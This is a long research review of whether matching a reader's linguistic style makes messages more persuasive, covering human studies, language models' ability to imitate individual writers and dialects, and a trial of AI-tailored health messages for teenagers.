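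Other measures record who is matching whom by checking whether a reply contains a kind of word that the previous speaker has just used, but message length can distort them. A long question tends to get a long answer, and a longer message is more likely to contain any kind of word, such as an article or a preposition. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, observe that this would create apparent matching even on words whose second letter is "r".

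They tested how much the length of the reply affected apparent matching in 51,498 utterances from US Supreme Court hearings and more than 30,000 from discussions among Wikipedia editors. For each of eight categories of words, they calculated how far its presence in one utterance helped to predict its presence in the reply, then repeated the calculation allowing for the reply's length. In the court data, this reduced apparent matching on impersonal pronouns by a factor of about 6.7, on auxiliary verbs by 5.3 and on articles by 4.8. When judges answered lawyers, matching on five of the eight categories fell almost to zero. Some matching remained, for example on personal pronouns.

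The correction also weakens the evidence that matching signals deference. Earlier researchers had found that lawyers match judges more than judges match lawyers, but Gao and colleagues found that most of this imbalance disappeared when they accounted for length.

### Debates, forum arguments and book reviews

In the best-known study linking style matching to public opinion, Romero and colleagues analyzed 26 US presidential debates from 1976 to 2012. They measured how often a candidate used each of eight categories of function word right after another participant had used it. To allow for each candidate's ordinary habits, they shuffled the order of the utterances 10,000 times and calculated how far the real figure differed from the shuffled ones. They then compared Gallup polls from before and after each debate, using the median of several polls to reduce noise.

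Candidates who matched gained an average of 0.81 points in the polls, and those who did not match lost 0.73. The link held when the researchers compared candidates only with themselves and allowed for differences between election years. Candidates who rose in the polls also matched increasingly as a debate went on, while those who fell matched less.

This pattern doesn't show that resembling a voter persuades that voter. The candidates matched opponents, moderators and questioners, but the people who may have changed their minds were watching at home, and nobody measured how they spoke. Liking, shared identity and feeling understood all concern the person whose style is matched, so they can't directly explain an onlooker's reaction. Onlookers could have reacted to how easy the exchange was to follow, or to the impression that a candidate was answering the question.

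The numbers are also less reliable than they look. When one candidate gains in the polls, the other usually loses, so the 26 debates provide fewer independent cases than data points. Shuffling the utterances doesn't solve the length problem, because long questions are still linked to long answers in the real debates but not in the shuffled comparison. A candidate who is having a good night may also both follow the conversation closely and impress viewers, without either causing the other.

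Romero and colleagues tested for a causal effect with an experiment. They had 88 business students negotiate a job offer by text and chose two of the transcripts, one in which the job candidate matched the recruiter more than the reverse and one in which the recruiter did more of the matching. They then asked 79 people to read one transcript each and judge who had done better, and kept the ratings of the 70 who passed an attention check. On a scale from 1 (the candidate did better) to 5 (the recruiter did better), the average rating was 2.00 when the candidate had matched more and 2.59 when the recruiter had.

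The researchers conclude that matching caused the difference, but they compared two conversations between different people rather than editing one transcript to create the other. Though alike in emotional tone and in how well each side did, the conversations could differ in everything else, such as how shrewdly each person bargained. Assigning readers at random shows that one transcript made the candidate look better, but not that function words were the reason. The readers were again onlookers, who judged a performance and were not asked to change their own views.

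ChangeMyView is a better place to look for persuasion. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta and explains what changed. Researchers can therefore compare a reply with the language of the person it was meant to persuade, and measure persuasion by whether that person acknowledges a change of mind.

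In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post and used many of the same words. For example, one poster thought drivers should choose their own speed. A challenger who described the danger of cars doing 35 and 65 in the same lane got a delta, while one who asked who would define reckless driving did not. They analyzed 3,456 such pairs and kept another 807 to test their predictions.

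They separated two kinds of overlap between post and reply. Content words, such as "speed" or "reckless", carry the topic. Stopwords are very common words, mostly function words such as "the" and "of". As a share of the words used, successful replies had less overlap with the post in content words but more in stopwords. At first sight this seems to support style matching, since it suggests that successful replies said something new in the poster's manner.

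The stopword half of the result is weak support for matching because it depends on reply length. Successful replies were longer, and when Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter, successful replies had *less* stopword overlap with the post. They caution that cutting removes a good deal of text, so the reversal doesn't prove that the original pattern was false.

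The content-word result held after the cut and was the strongest single predictor of success. It can be explained without any theory of style, since a reply that repeats the poster's vocabulary probably adds little the poster had not already considered. In new discussions, a model using measures of overlap identified the winning reply 65.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a model that used only the words of the replies. Tan and colleagues rightly describe this as interplay between the two texts, but much of the benefit seems to come from differing from the reader.

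They make no claim about causes. A challenger writes the opening reply before the poster decides on it, so the poster's change of mind can't have shaped the wording, as it might have in other studies. But challengers who read a post carefully may both match its style and argue well.

Research on sales measures behaviour instead of opinions. In *More Than Words* (2013), Stephan Ludwig and colleagues studied Amazon customer reviews of books and each book's conversion rate, the share of visitors to its page who buy it. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, a product's conversion rate was higher when its reviews matched the linguistic style of the group interested in that kind of product. Ludwig's team tracked changes over time, so lasting differences in quality between books can't explain the pattern.

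Here "matching" means something closer to expected wording than to similar wording, because the standard was the typical style of a product group rather than any particular shopper's own writing. A fantasy reader who writes dry emails may still expect fantasy reviews to follow the genre's usual style. A review in that style could also show that its author knows the genre. The direction of cause is uncertain too, because a book that is becoming popular with devoted fantasy readers will gain both reviews in their style and more buyers.

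### Matching that follows agreement

In most conversations, people who already like or agree with each other have reason to talk alike. If so, a high LSM score may be a result of rapport, and copying someone's style would not produce agreement.

The speed-dating study shows how hard it is to tell whether resemblance persuades. Among pairs with LSM scores above the median, 33.3% both wanted to meet again, compared with 9.1% of the rest. With 40 dates in the study, those percentages imply 6 of 18 and 2 of 22, so the contrast depends on eight successful dates. Ireland et al. also collected instant messages from 86 couples and found that 76.7% of those above the median were still together three months later, compared with 53.5% of the others. They acknowledge that the data are correlational and suspect that matching and interest reinforce each other. Someone who finds a date engaging listens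 harder and may match more as a result.

The speed daters also rated how much they had in common with each partner, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the LSM score (0.06). This counts against the simplest version of the liking route, in which people like those who resemble them because they notice the resemblance, since the daters apparently did not notice similarity in language style.

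*Language-Style Similarity and Social Networks* offers better evidence on whether similar style or friendship comes first, because it measured both twice. It used essays from a complete cohort of 285 students and 1.7 million reviews by 159,651 users of Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses. People with similar styles were more likely to become friends and stay friends, and friends' styles then grew more alike. Similarity and friendship therefore seem to increase each other, so comparing friends' messages at only one point in time will overstate how much similarity helped bring them together.

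A business can see the same thing in its customers. Liu and colleagues analyzed 69,463 posts by 9,777 members of an online community run by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The more often the company had replied to members, the closer their later posts came to the company's style, though longer replies went with less matching. Because the customers were the ones adapting, a marketing department that looked only at LSM scores might wrongly conclude that it had won them over by writing like them.

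Matching need not reflect goodwill either. Romero and colleagues note that people in a bitter dispute also score highly on style matching, since they tend to be angry in similar ways. Students whose essays are closer to their teachers' style tend to earn higher grades. This may be because teachers favour their own style, or only because diligent students read the question closely and write well.

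Studies of counselling disagree on whether better sessions have more style matching or less. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) reports that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2019) found higher language style matching (LSM) scores in better sessions, while Althoff and colleagues (2016) found lower ones. Pérez-Rosas's team attributed the difference to the setting, because their counsellors met clients face to face and Althoff's exchanged text messages. Perhaps a counsellor should not sound like a person in crisis. If the effect of matching depends this much on the setting, a correlation from one setting is a poor guide to another, and an AI system that sends written messages is closer to Althoff's setting.

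### Experiments on orders, accents and slang

An experimenter can avoid these problems by deciding who gets the matching wording. In *Mimicry for Money* (2003), Rick van Baaren and colleagues did this in a Dutch restaurant. A waitress repeated some customers' orders word for word and only acknowledged the orders of others. The customers whose words she repeated tipped her more. In a second experiment, the tips from those customers were also larger than her usual tips before the study.

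This is good evidence that copying people can affect how they behave. However, the waitress copied the content of her customers' orders, which she could have repeated in any style. Hearing "one lasagne and two beers" repeated assures a customer that the right food is coming. A tip is also a reward for someone the customer has met, not a change of opinion. The result fits the idea that people respond well to feeling understood, but it provides little evidence about whether a stranger's letter would work better if it used prepositions as often as the reader does.

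Research on negotiation has the same limit. Romero and colleagues cite Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011), in which negotiators who copied their opponent's language early on gained trust and then better terms. Romero and colleagues class this copying as matching of content as well.

Giles ran one of the few early experiments to measure attitude change. In *Communicative Effectiveness as a Function of Accented Speech* (1973), he had British secondary school pupils read an argument against capital punishment or hear it in different accents. The accents were the prestigious "received pronunciation" and the regional accents of South Wales, Somerset and Birmingham. Pupils thought the argument was better in the prestigious accent, but the regional voices changed their views more.

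Because the argument stayed the same, the accent must have made the difference. The version rated most convincing was not the one that persuaded pupils, which is early evidence that such ratings can be unreliable. It is less clear that the result supports resemblance, because the regional accents came from three different parts of Britain and no pupil could have shared all of them. Pupils may have found any regional voice more sincere. To isolate resemblance, an experimenter would need to use the swap design, with accents in place of written styles, and show that Welsh pupils respond best to the Welsh voice and Somerset pupils to the Somerset one.

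Written slang is closer to what a persuasive text system would produce. loveLife, a South African campaign to prevent HIV among young people, printed its messages in English teenage slang and said young people could relate to it. One warning read, "The days of the playa are over." Elvis Saal tested this claim about slang in several experiments and reported them most fully in *To use or not to use teenage Afrikaans in HIV prevention messages* (2012).

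Saal recognised that adults might get teenage slang wrong. He translated the loveLife text into standard Afrikaans and asked 75 pupils from three schools near Pretoria to put it into the slang they actually used. For example, pupils at one school offered "dol" for "girl", while pupils at the other two offered "chick". Because the answers differed between schools, Saal made two slang versions, one for each group. He calls the groups Coloured and White Afrikaans teenagers, using South African terms for the communities where the schools mostly stood. Another 255 pupils then each read either the loveLife original, the version in their own group's slang or the standard Afrikaans version.

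| Pupils who said they liked the language | loveLife slang | Own group's slang | Standard Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured Afrikaans group | 23 of 29 | 41 of 50 | 24 of 27 |
| White Afrikaans group | 21 of 46 | 21 of 55 | 28 of 47 |

Differences between the versions were not statistically significant in either group. In the Coloured group, 54% of the pupils who read their own slang said they liked it because it was "the way we speak". But the resemblance made no reliable difference to whether they would want the writer as a friend. After reading their own slang, 33 of 50 said yes, compared with 16 of 27 after reading standard Afrikaans. They judged the writer by the advice, which was the same in every version.

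White pupils, by contrast, found the slang inappropriate for a text about HIV, and called it "unprofessional" or said it had "no class". They did not recognise it as their own, though pupils from the same schools had written it. One explanation is that they compared the printed leaflet with how leaflets usually sound rather than with how they talk to friends. Saal drew on both language expectancy theory and accommodation theory, and asked readers separately whether the language was unexpected and whether they liked it. White pupils found both kinds of slang more unexpected than standard Afrikaans and tended to dislike them, so their expectations of a health leaflet outweighed any appeal of their own slang.

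The comparison with loveLife's slang is less informative, because that text was in English and the others were in Afrikaans. The questionnaire measured how much pupils liked the language and the writer, but not whether they had changed their views about having several partners.

Readers can enjoy a text but dislike its language. *The effect of language style in message-based HIV preventions* (Saal, 2008), which reports an earlier experiment in English, found that participants enjoyed a text in authentic teenage slang more than the loveLife and Standard English versions, but disliked its language more than they disliked Standard English. A designer would therefore have chosen or dropped the slang depending on whether they asked readers about their enjoyment of the text or about its language.

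Related South African experiments did measure persuasion. In Eersterust, one of the suburbs where Saal worked, researchers compared an HIV brochure in standard Afrikaans with one in Tsotsitaal, a slang widely spoken there. Readers found the standard version significantly more persuasive and its writer more credible. They also felt more similar to the writer of the standard version, so the slang had not created the sense of resemblance that was supposed to persuade them.

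The most direct test was with teenagers in Pretoria who speak Sepedi, one of South Africa's official languages. Like Saal's Coloured Afrikaans pupils, they received a slang version of the message that young people had written. They clearly liked it and thought it was similar to how they speak, so both conditions for the liking and identity routes were met. But they did not think better of the writer, and the slang version was no more persuasive than the standard one. One experiment can't rule out a small effect, but in this one the proposed chain broke between liking the style and thinking better of the writer.

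## Can language models write in a listener's style?

A persuasive text system must produce the listener's style, such as teenage slang, without help from people who use it. If it does this badly, we learn little from its messages about whether matching a listener's style persuades.

A language model can come to write like a user through drift or imitation. In drift, its replies grow more like the user's messages without anyone asking for this, as when a chatbot answers "lol thank you" with "LOL". In imitation, a designer gives the model a description or samples of someone's writing and tells it to write the same way. Style matching relies on imitation, but drift can affect any experiment in which people chat with a model.

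### Drift without instructions

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) measured drift using existing conversations between two people. The researchers showed a model at least the first five turns and had it take over one speaker's part from the sixth. They then compared each model reply with what the person had said at that point and with a random line from the same collection.

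The study tested sixteen models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Half were pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text. The other half were instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in responding to requests, as chatbots do.

Pairing each of the 16 models with each of the three dialogue collections gives 48 cases. The table shows how many of these had model replies that were clearly closer to the other speaker's latest turn than the comparison text was.

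| Feature | Closer than random text | Closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Function words (LSM score) | 44 of 48 on average | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the category |
| Names and other proper nouns | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Reuse of the other speaker's words | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

Models therefore do drift toward the other speaker's style, often further than people do, but some of the function-word result is probably an artefact. The largest pretrained Llama used fewer quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") than the human speakers, whether or not the other person had just used one. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some" baby's breath, while Llama asks about delivery. Neither the customer nor Llama used a quantifier, so they count as a perfect match, although Llama has only left out a fairly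 rare kind of word.

Instruction-tuned models generally drifted less towards the other speaker's style than pretrained ones, which often brought them closer to human behaviour. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining teaches a model to fit the preceding text, and most documents keep to one style, while instruction tuning encourages it to add new information. Instruction tuning also seems to leave a model with habits of its own, and a model that has the same habits with everyone will match few people closely. For example, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma used more conjunctions than the person it replaced in 47% of its replies.

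The dialogues are a poor sample of conversations with AI. They came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday exchanges written by English learners, and none involved a person asking a chatbot for help. The film scripts were also a weak human baseline. Screenwriters' lines matched the preceding line better than random lines did on only one of nine categories of function word, so a model could match more closely than the screenwriters and still match very little. The models' first replies also resembled earlier lines by the speaker they had replaced, which suggests that the models were partly continuing a character.

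Recordings of real speech show less drift, at least in grammar. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammatical rules. In "he be walking to school", for example, "be" marks a habit. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini each wrote the next turn 50 times per excerpt, following a one-line summary of its content. The instructions did not mention dialect.

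Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the models' turns contained at least one of five features of the dialect, compared with 14% of the human turns. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only 100 human turns. Failure to recognise the dialect doesn't explain the gap. Gemini identified the features most accurately when it reasoned before answering, but it also used them least in that mode.

Drift is a problem for experimenters because a chatbot in the comparison group also reads what participants write. Unless researchers hold its style fixed, it may match their style a little too, which would shrink the measured benefit of deliberate matching.

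### Four ways to imitate a writer

Suppose a designer wants a model to write the message about eating less meat in Ben's style. The easiest method is to describe that style in the prompt, for example as short sentences, no capitals and a joke at the end. The designer can write the description or have another model write it from Ben's old messages. Either way, the description will leave out much of what makes Ben's writing recognisable.

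A second method is to put samples of Ben's writing in the prompt and ask the model to write in the same style. If Ben has written a lot, software can first retrieve the samples most relevant to the task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* that this retrieval selects samples by subject, so the model receives Ben's opinions about lunch mixed with his style.

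Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training, here on Ben's texts, so that his wording becomes more probable. To save money, engineers usually train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, each person's add-on took one to two minutes to train and used 17 megabytes of storage. The larger problem is that most people have not written enough for the model to learn much.

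The fourth method, activation steering, changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. These numbers, called activations, represent the text at each stage of processing. Zhang and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Take some prompts that Ben has already answered, such as the subject lines of emails, and have a model write a generic answer to each.
2. Run Ben's answers and the generic ones through the model and record the activations for each.
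3. Subtract the generic activations from Ben's and average the differences. Both answers deal with the same subject, so what remains should mostly be style. This average is Ben's style vector.
4. When the model writes something new, add a multiple of the vector to its activations:

new activation = old activation + α × style vector

A larger α pushes the text harder towards Ben's style. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) explains that steering, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each person's vector takes up about 0.01 megabytes. But using a single vector assumes that Ben has a single style, so the paper adds local vectors for how a person's writing varies with context.

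### How researchers check an imitation

Researchers usually check the rewritten text for style accuracy, preserved meaning and fluency. Style accuracy is how closely the text resembles the target's writing. To measure it, researchers may use a program trained on texts by known authors, which predicts who wrote the text or calculates how much it differs from the target's real writing. Preserved meaning is whether the text still makes the same claims as the original, which researchers often estimate with a program that scores how similar the two are in meaning. Fluency is whether the text reads as natural, grammatical language.

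A system can do well on any one check by failing another. If it returns the original message unchanged, it preserves meaning and fluency but doesn't adopt Ben's style. It could also match his style perfectly by sending him one of his own old messages, but that would lose the point about beef.

A small Llama model copied the samples it was given when Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, prompted it to rewrite texts in the style of Reddit users. Its outputs scored higher for style on one measure than those from their own steering method (0.85 compared with 0.66), but lower for meaning (0.29 compared with 0.68), and averaged 23 times the length of the originals. Checking for copied wording is therefore as necessary as the other three checks.

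As Tran and colleagues raised the steering strength, α, the style score rose to a peak, after which meaning deteriorated sharply. They had to search for a suitable strength for each text and reject outputs that repeated themselves or broke off.

### Tests on ordinary people's writing

Celebrities and famous novelists are easy to imitate because models were trained on so much of their work. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 less famous writers of emails, news articles, forum posts and blogs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers gave each model a summary of a real text and five samples of its author's writing, then asked it to write the text in that author's style. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

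One program then judged whether the imitation and the real text had the same author. Another listed the five likeliest authors. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Genre | Judged to be the same author: no samples | Five samples | Author among five likeliest: no samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93% | 95% | 84% | 87% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% | 29% | 60% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% | 19% | 27% |
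| Blogs | 8% | 19% | 17% | 39% |

The high figures for news are mostly not due to imitation, since GPT-4o did almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and the programs use subject matter as a clue. Writing samples made the most difference for emails and blogs, but imitations of bloggers still usually failed. A system texting a teenager would most often have to copy informal writing.

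Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten barely changed the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations harder to attribute to the writers they imitated. Wang and colleagues suggest that same-topic samples show too little of a writer's range.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested more recent models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, then imitated that person's style in a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if an authorship program found it similar enough to the real reviews to attribute them to the same person. The researchers had chosen the most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, which should have made the task easier.

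| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under each of two prompts, one of which forbade copying, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the samples. By comparison, the two halves of the reviewers' own texts had 58 exact matches. Gemini also reused one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", with "the developers" in place of "fitbit".

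Most models imitated consistent writers better, but whether a writer's style was unusual made no reliable difference. The models also kept styles of their own. A program using only word frequencies could identify which of the six models, or a human, wrote a review with about 87% accuracy.

The two studies used different writers and different pass marks, so their percentages can't show a trend. The newer models still had not solved the problem, and the one that seemed to have improved was mostly copying. All of these models came out before 2026, so current ones may do better.

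### When fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning has produced the most convincing imitations, but the authors imitated had published a great deal. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared imitations of published authors by models and by trained creative writers. When the models had only instructions and samples, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions for faithfulness to the author's style. After the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works, the readers strongly preferred the AI versions, and the odds ratio for choosing AI rose from 0.16 to 8.16, where 1 means no preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal.

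Results with social media posts are weaker. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that people could tell AI tweets from human ones 61.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 53.9% after, which is close to guessing. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found that fine-tuning beat prompting on English and German posts, though software could still detect the generated posts. Both papers concern whether a post sounds human, which it can do without sounding like Ben.

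*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods by adding them one at a time to nine openly available models, most of them small. The models wrote replies for users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and a program tried to tell these from human replies. Describing the user made little difference to the program's accuracy. Adding ten samples of the user's replies lowered it by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier.

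Pagan and colleagues found that replies that sounded more human were less similar in meaning to the user's actual replies. They call this a trade-off between style and meaning. Their models had to predict what the user would want to say. In persuasion, the designer supplies the content, so the trade-off may be milder.

### Dialects and stereotypes

A dialect is in one way easier to imitate than a person's style, because a model can learn it from many speakers. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 27B with human interviews and tweets. People in the interviews used "ain't" in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while Gemma used it in 254 and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. All three models used the habitual "be" less than half as often as people did. To imitate a dialect,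 a model needs to learn both its features and how often speakers use each one.

The simulated interviews also contained stereotypes. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and often found absent fathers, gangs, poverty and escape through basketball, along with some pride in Black history and culture. The prompt for these interviews gave the speaker's race, gender and city and asked for a life story, without naming the dialect. The prompt for tweets asked for the dialect, and their subjects were mostly unproblematic. The stereotypes may therefore come more from inventing a life story than from using the dialect. A system that rewrites a fixed message about beef has less room to invent a life story.

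A model could still caricature the wording. Fleisig and colleagues (2024), cited by De Timmerman and colleagues, found that telling a model to match a speaker's variety of English increased stereotyping. But in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), human judges rated AI-written African American English about as highly as human-written texts, and sometimes thought it more typical of Black Americans. A single text can seem authentic to a judge even if the model uses some features too often across thousands of texts.

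### Could weak imitation explain why matching fails to persuade?

Poor imitation could explain some failures, because the fit with a particular reader (*m* in the earlier notation) can add little if the message barely resembles that reader's writing. Gupta and Ishihara's distances give a rough idea of how close the models came. Reviews by different people were 0.37 apart on average, and the chosen reviewers' own reviews were 0.13 apart. Gemini's imitations were 0.30 from the real reviews, about 30% of the way from a stranger's writing to the reviewer's own. Claude's were 0.38 away, no closer than a stranger's.

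Suppose persuasion rises in proportion to resemblance, and a perfect match would add 0.10 standard deviations. A 30% match would then add only 0.03, and an experiment would need about eleven times as many participants to detect it as to detect the full effect. A study that put a few samples of the listener's writing in a prompt and found no effect might easily have missed a real one.

That calculation uses a program to measure resemblance, and readers may care about other features. Emojis and hashtags are easy to notice and fairly easy to copy. In Pagan and colleagues' tests on X, they became less useful for spotting AI replies once the models had better prompts, while word length and hostility remained useful. If matching fails to persuade, weak imitation is therefore a better explanation under theories in which resemblance works unnoticed, such as the idea that familiar sentence patterns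 are easier to read, than under theories in which it works through visible signs of a shared identity.

Weak imitation also cannot explain the Sepedi result, because people had written the slang and readers recognised it as their own. For AI-written messages, researchers can test this explanation by checking whether each message is closer to its own reader's writing than to other participants'. If it is, and the message still persuades no better, weak imitation is a much less likely explanation.

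## What happened when messages were matched to each reader's own style?

The most direct test of style matching is Erasmus University Rotterdam's lunch trial, which compared health messages rewritten in each teenager's style with neutral originals. Other researchers have tried similar ideas with chatbots and voice assistants, but most measured what people thought of the system rather than whether they changed their minds.

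### How the lunch trial worked

The 587 participants were aged 13 to 16 and lived in the UK or Ireland. Norstat, a research panel company, recruited them through their parents. Strict vegetarians and vegans could not take part, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's registration. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups of similar size.

| Group | First week | Second week |
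|---|---|---|
| No messages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Neutral messages | Neutral | Neutral |
| Tailored messages | Own style | Own style |
| Both kinds | Neutral for half, own style for half | The other kind |

In the last group, the researchers could compare the same person's lunches under each kind of message, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as how much they like beans.

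The researchers collected writing samples with a chat game they built called BetweenUs, which children helped design. It resembles *Among Us*, where players try to spot an imposter. Four anonymous players discuss a topic such as watching football. Investigators give their real opinion, while an imposter has to argue against their own without getting caught. Each game has three eight-minute one-to-one chats and a five-minute group chat, so it provides at most 29 minutes of conversation from each teenager.

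The game produces informal writing like the messages teenagers send each other, without requiring anyone to share private ones. The trial therefore tests the effect of wording similar to the reader's own, not wording the reader expects. Playing the imposter may also have changed how some of the teenagers wrote.

The rewriting had four steps:

1. The researchers kept only the messages that were longer than that teenager's median, which removed the likes of "hi".
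2. Mistral-large, a language model, wrote a neutral version of each remaining message. This gave pairs of texts with the same content, one in the teenager's style and one without it.
3. The model compared the pairs and described the teenager's function words, tone, favourite phrases and use of emojis.
4. It then rewrote ten health messages in that style.

The ten originals were four or five sentences long and gave reasons based on health, the environment or animal welfare. They included statistics and used suggestions instead of orders. The researchers wrote them in an active, conversational voice so that the tailored versions would not be more persuasive merely because they were livelier. This makes the comparison fairer than in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where the comparison style was deliberately flat.

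The researchers also checked the rewriting in a separate study of several Mistral and GPT models. All the models captured people's styles well and scored very high on preserving meaning and on fluency.

During the trial, a phone app delivered one message each school day for two weeks, and each message disappeared at midnight. Everyone, including the group that received no messages, reported their lunches daily and said whether they were plant-based, so the reporting itself can't explain a difference between the groups. Teenagers who had been reading about the benefits of plants might have exaggerated how many plants they ate, but this should have affected the neutral and tailored groups about equally.

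### What the teenagers ate

Teenagers who received messages of either kind chose plant-based lunches more and more often as the trial went on, compared with those who received none. *The Effect of AI-based Linguistically Tailored Health Messages on Plant-Based Lunch Choices* gives an odds ratio of 1.06 for this difference, with a 95% credible interval of 1.02 to 1.09. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups have the same odds. A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model.

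Tailoring added almost nothing. The odds ratio for tailored against neutral messages was 1.01, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.05. The probability that tailoring helped at all was 73%, where 50% would mean no evidence either way.

The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor for tailoring was 0.12, meaning that the data were about eight times as probable if tailoring made no difference as they were if it made one. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now be about 89% confident that tailoring made no difference. The Bayes factor for messages compared with no messages was 35, which is strong evidence that the messages worked.

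A Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the researchers specify in advance as plausible. A hypothesis that allows for large effects can get a low factor even when there is a tiny true effect. So a factor of 0.12 is good evidence against a substantial benefit from tailoring, but much weaker evidence against a very small one.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

These odds ratios describe a trend over time and most likely show how much the odds changed with each day. A single comparison over the whole trial could not produce an interval as narrow as 0.98 to 1.05. About 440 teenagers received messages, and even if each had reported ten lunches, comparing half of those lunches with the other half would give an interval at least as wide as 0.90 to 1.14.

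Small daily changes add up over ten school days. If the groups started at the same level and diverged steadily, and 20 in every 100 teenagers without messages ate a plant-based lunch on the last day, a daily ratio of 1.06 implies that about 30 in 100 of those who received messages did so. If 30 is the figure for neutral messages, the best estimate for tailored ones is 32, with an interval from 26 to 40. The trial therefore does not rule out a benefit that a public health agency would want, although the evidence leans against one.

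The researchers planned the trial to detect a Cohen's *f* of 0.1, which for two groups means that their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. They calculated that they needed 592 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and the final sample was almost exactly that size. If we again assume a steady drift, the daily ratios convert to an average benefit of about 0.02 standard deviations over the two weeks, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.12. This rules out an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1.

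The planned effect size was optimistic. It came from two meta-analyses of online health programmes, which found average effects of 0.08 overall and 0.112 for diet, again on Cohen's *f*. Tailoring in those programmes can include giving different people different advice or reasons. Changing only the style will probably have a smaller effect, especially if the imitation is imperfect.

The trial compared matched messages with neutral originals, so it measured *q* + *m*, the general effect of rewriting plus the effect of the fit with the reader. That total was close to zero. Both effects may have been close to zero, or a benefit from the fit may have offset some harm from the rewriting. For instance, slang and emojis might make a statistic about acne seem less reliable to any teenager, but more familiar to the one whose slang it was. The trial couldn't distinguish between these cases because it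 had no swapped messages.

### Ratings in the second week

The second-week gains in ratings of the tailored messages had Bayes factors of 3.50 for relevance, 4.93 for personalisation and 3.38 for liking of the source. Someone who initially thought each gain was as likely as not should now be 77% to 83% confident in it, provided the researchers had chosen that measure beforehand.

The researchers had not predicted this pattern, since these analyses were exploratory. The registration lists eleven ratings of the messages and their source, from trust to annoyance. Two weeks of data gave about 22 chances for a gain to appear, so a few Bayes factors between 3 and 5 are not surprising. The researchers suggest that the benefits of tailoring grow with repeated exposure. That is plausible, because a teenager may need several messages before noticing that they all sound familiar. But confirming it would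 require predicting the pattern in advance and testing it in a new trial.

For one of the eleven ratings, participants judged whether the messages resembled how they would write to a friend. This was the trial's closest measure of whether readers thought the imitation worked, and the researchers do not report a gain on it. The teenagers may have found the messages more personal without recognising the style as their own.

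The registration listed attitudes to plant-based eating, intentions to eat that way, and actual diet as primary outcomes, but the summary of the results lists only lunch choice.

### Messages built from WhatsApp conversations

A study at the same university of 191 Dutch adolescents, aged 13 to 15, took its writing samples from real WhatsApp conversations rather than a game. The researchers used these samples to build a profile of each person's language. They then wrote health messages as Instagram posts and showed everyone 22 pairs, in which the two messages differed in one category of language.

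*A Match Made in Language* reports inconclusive evidence on whether similarity made adolescents prefer a message or find it more personal. The data fit an effect and no effect about equally well, so a larger study could still find a preference. The paper also reports moderate evidence that similarity did not make a message seem more effective.

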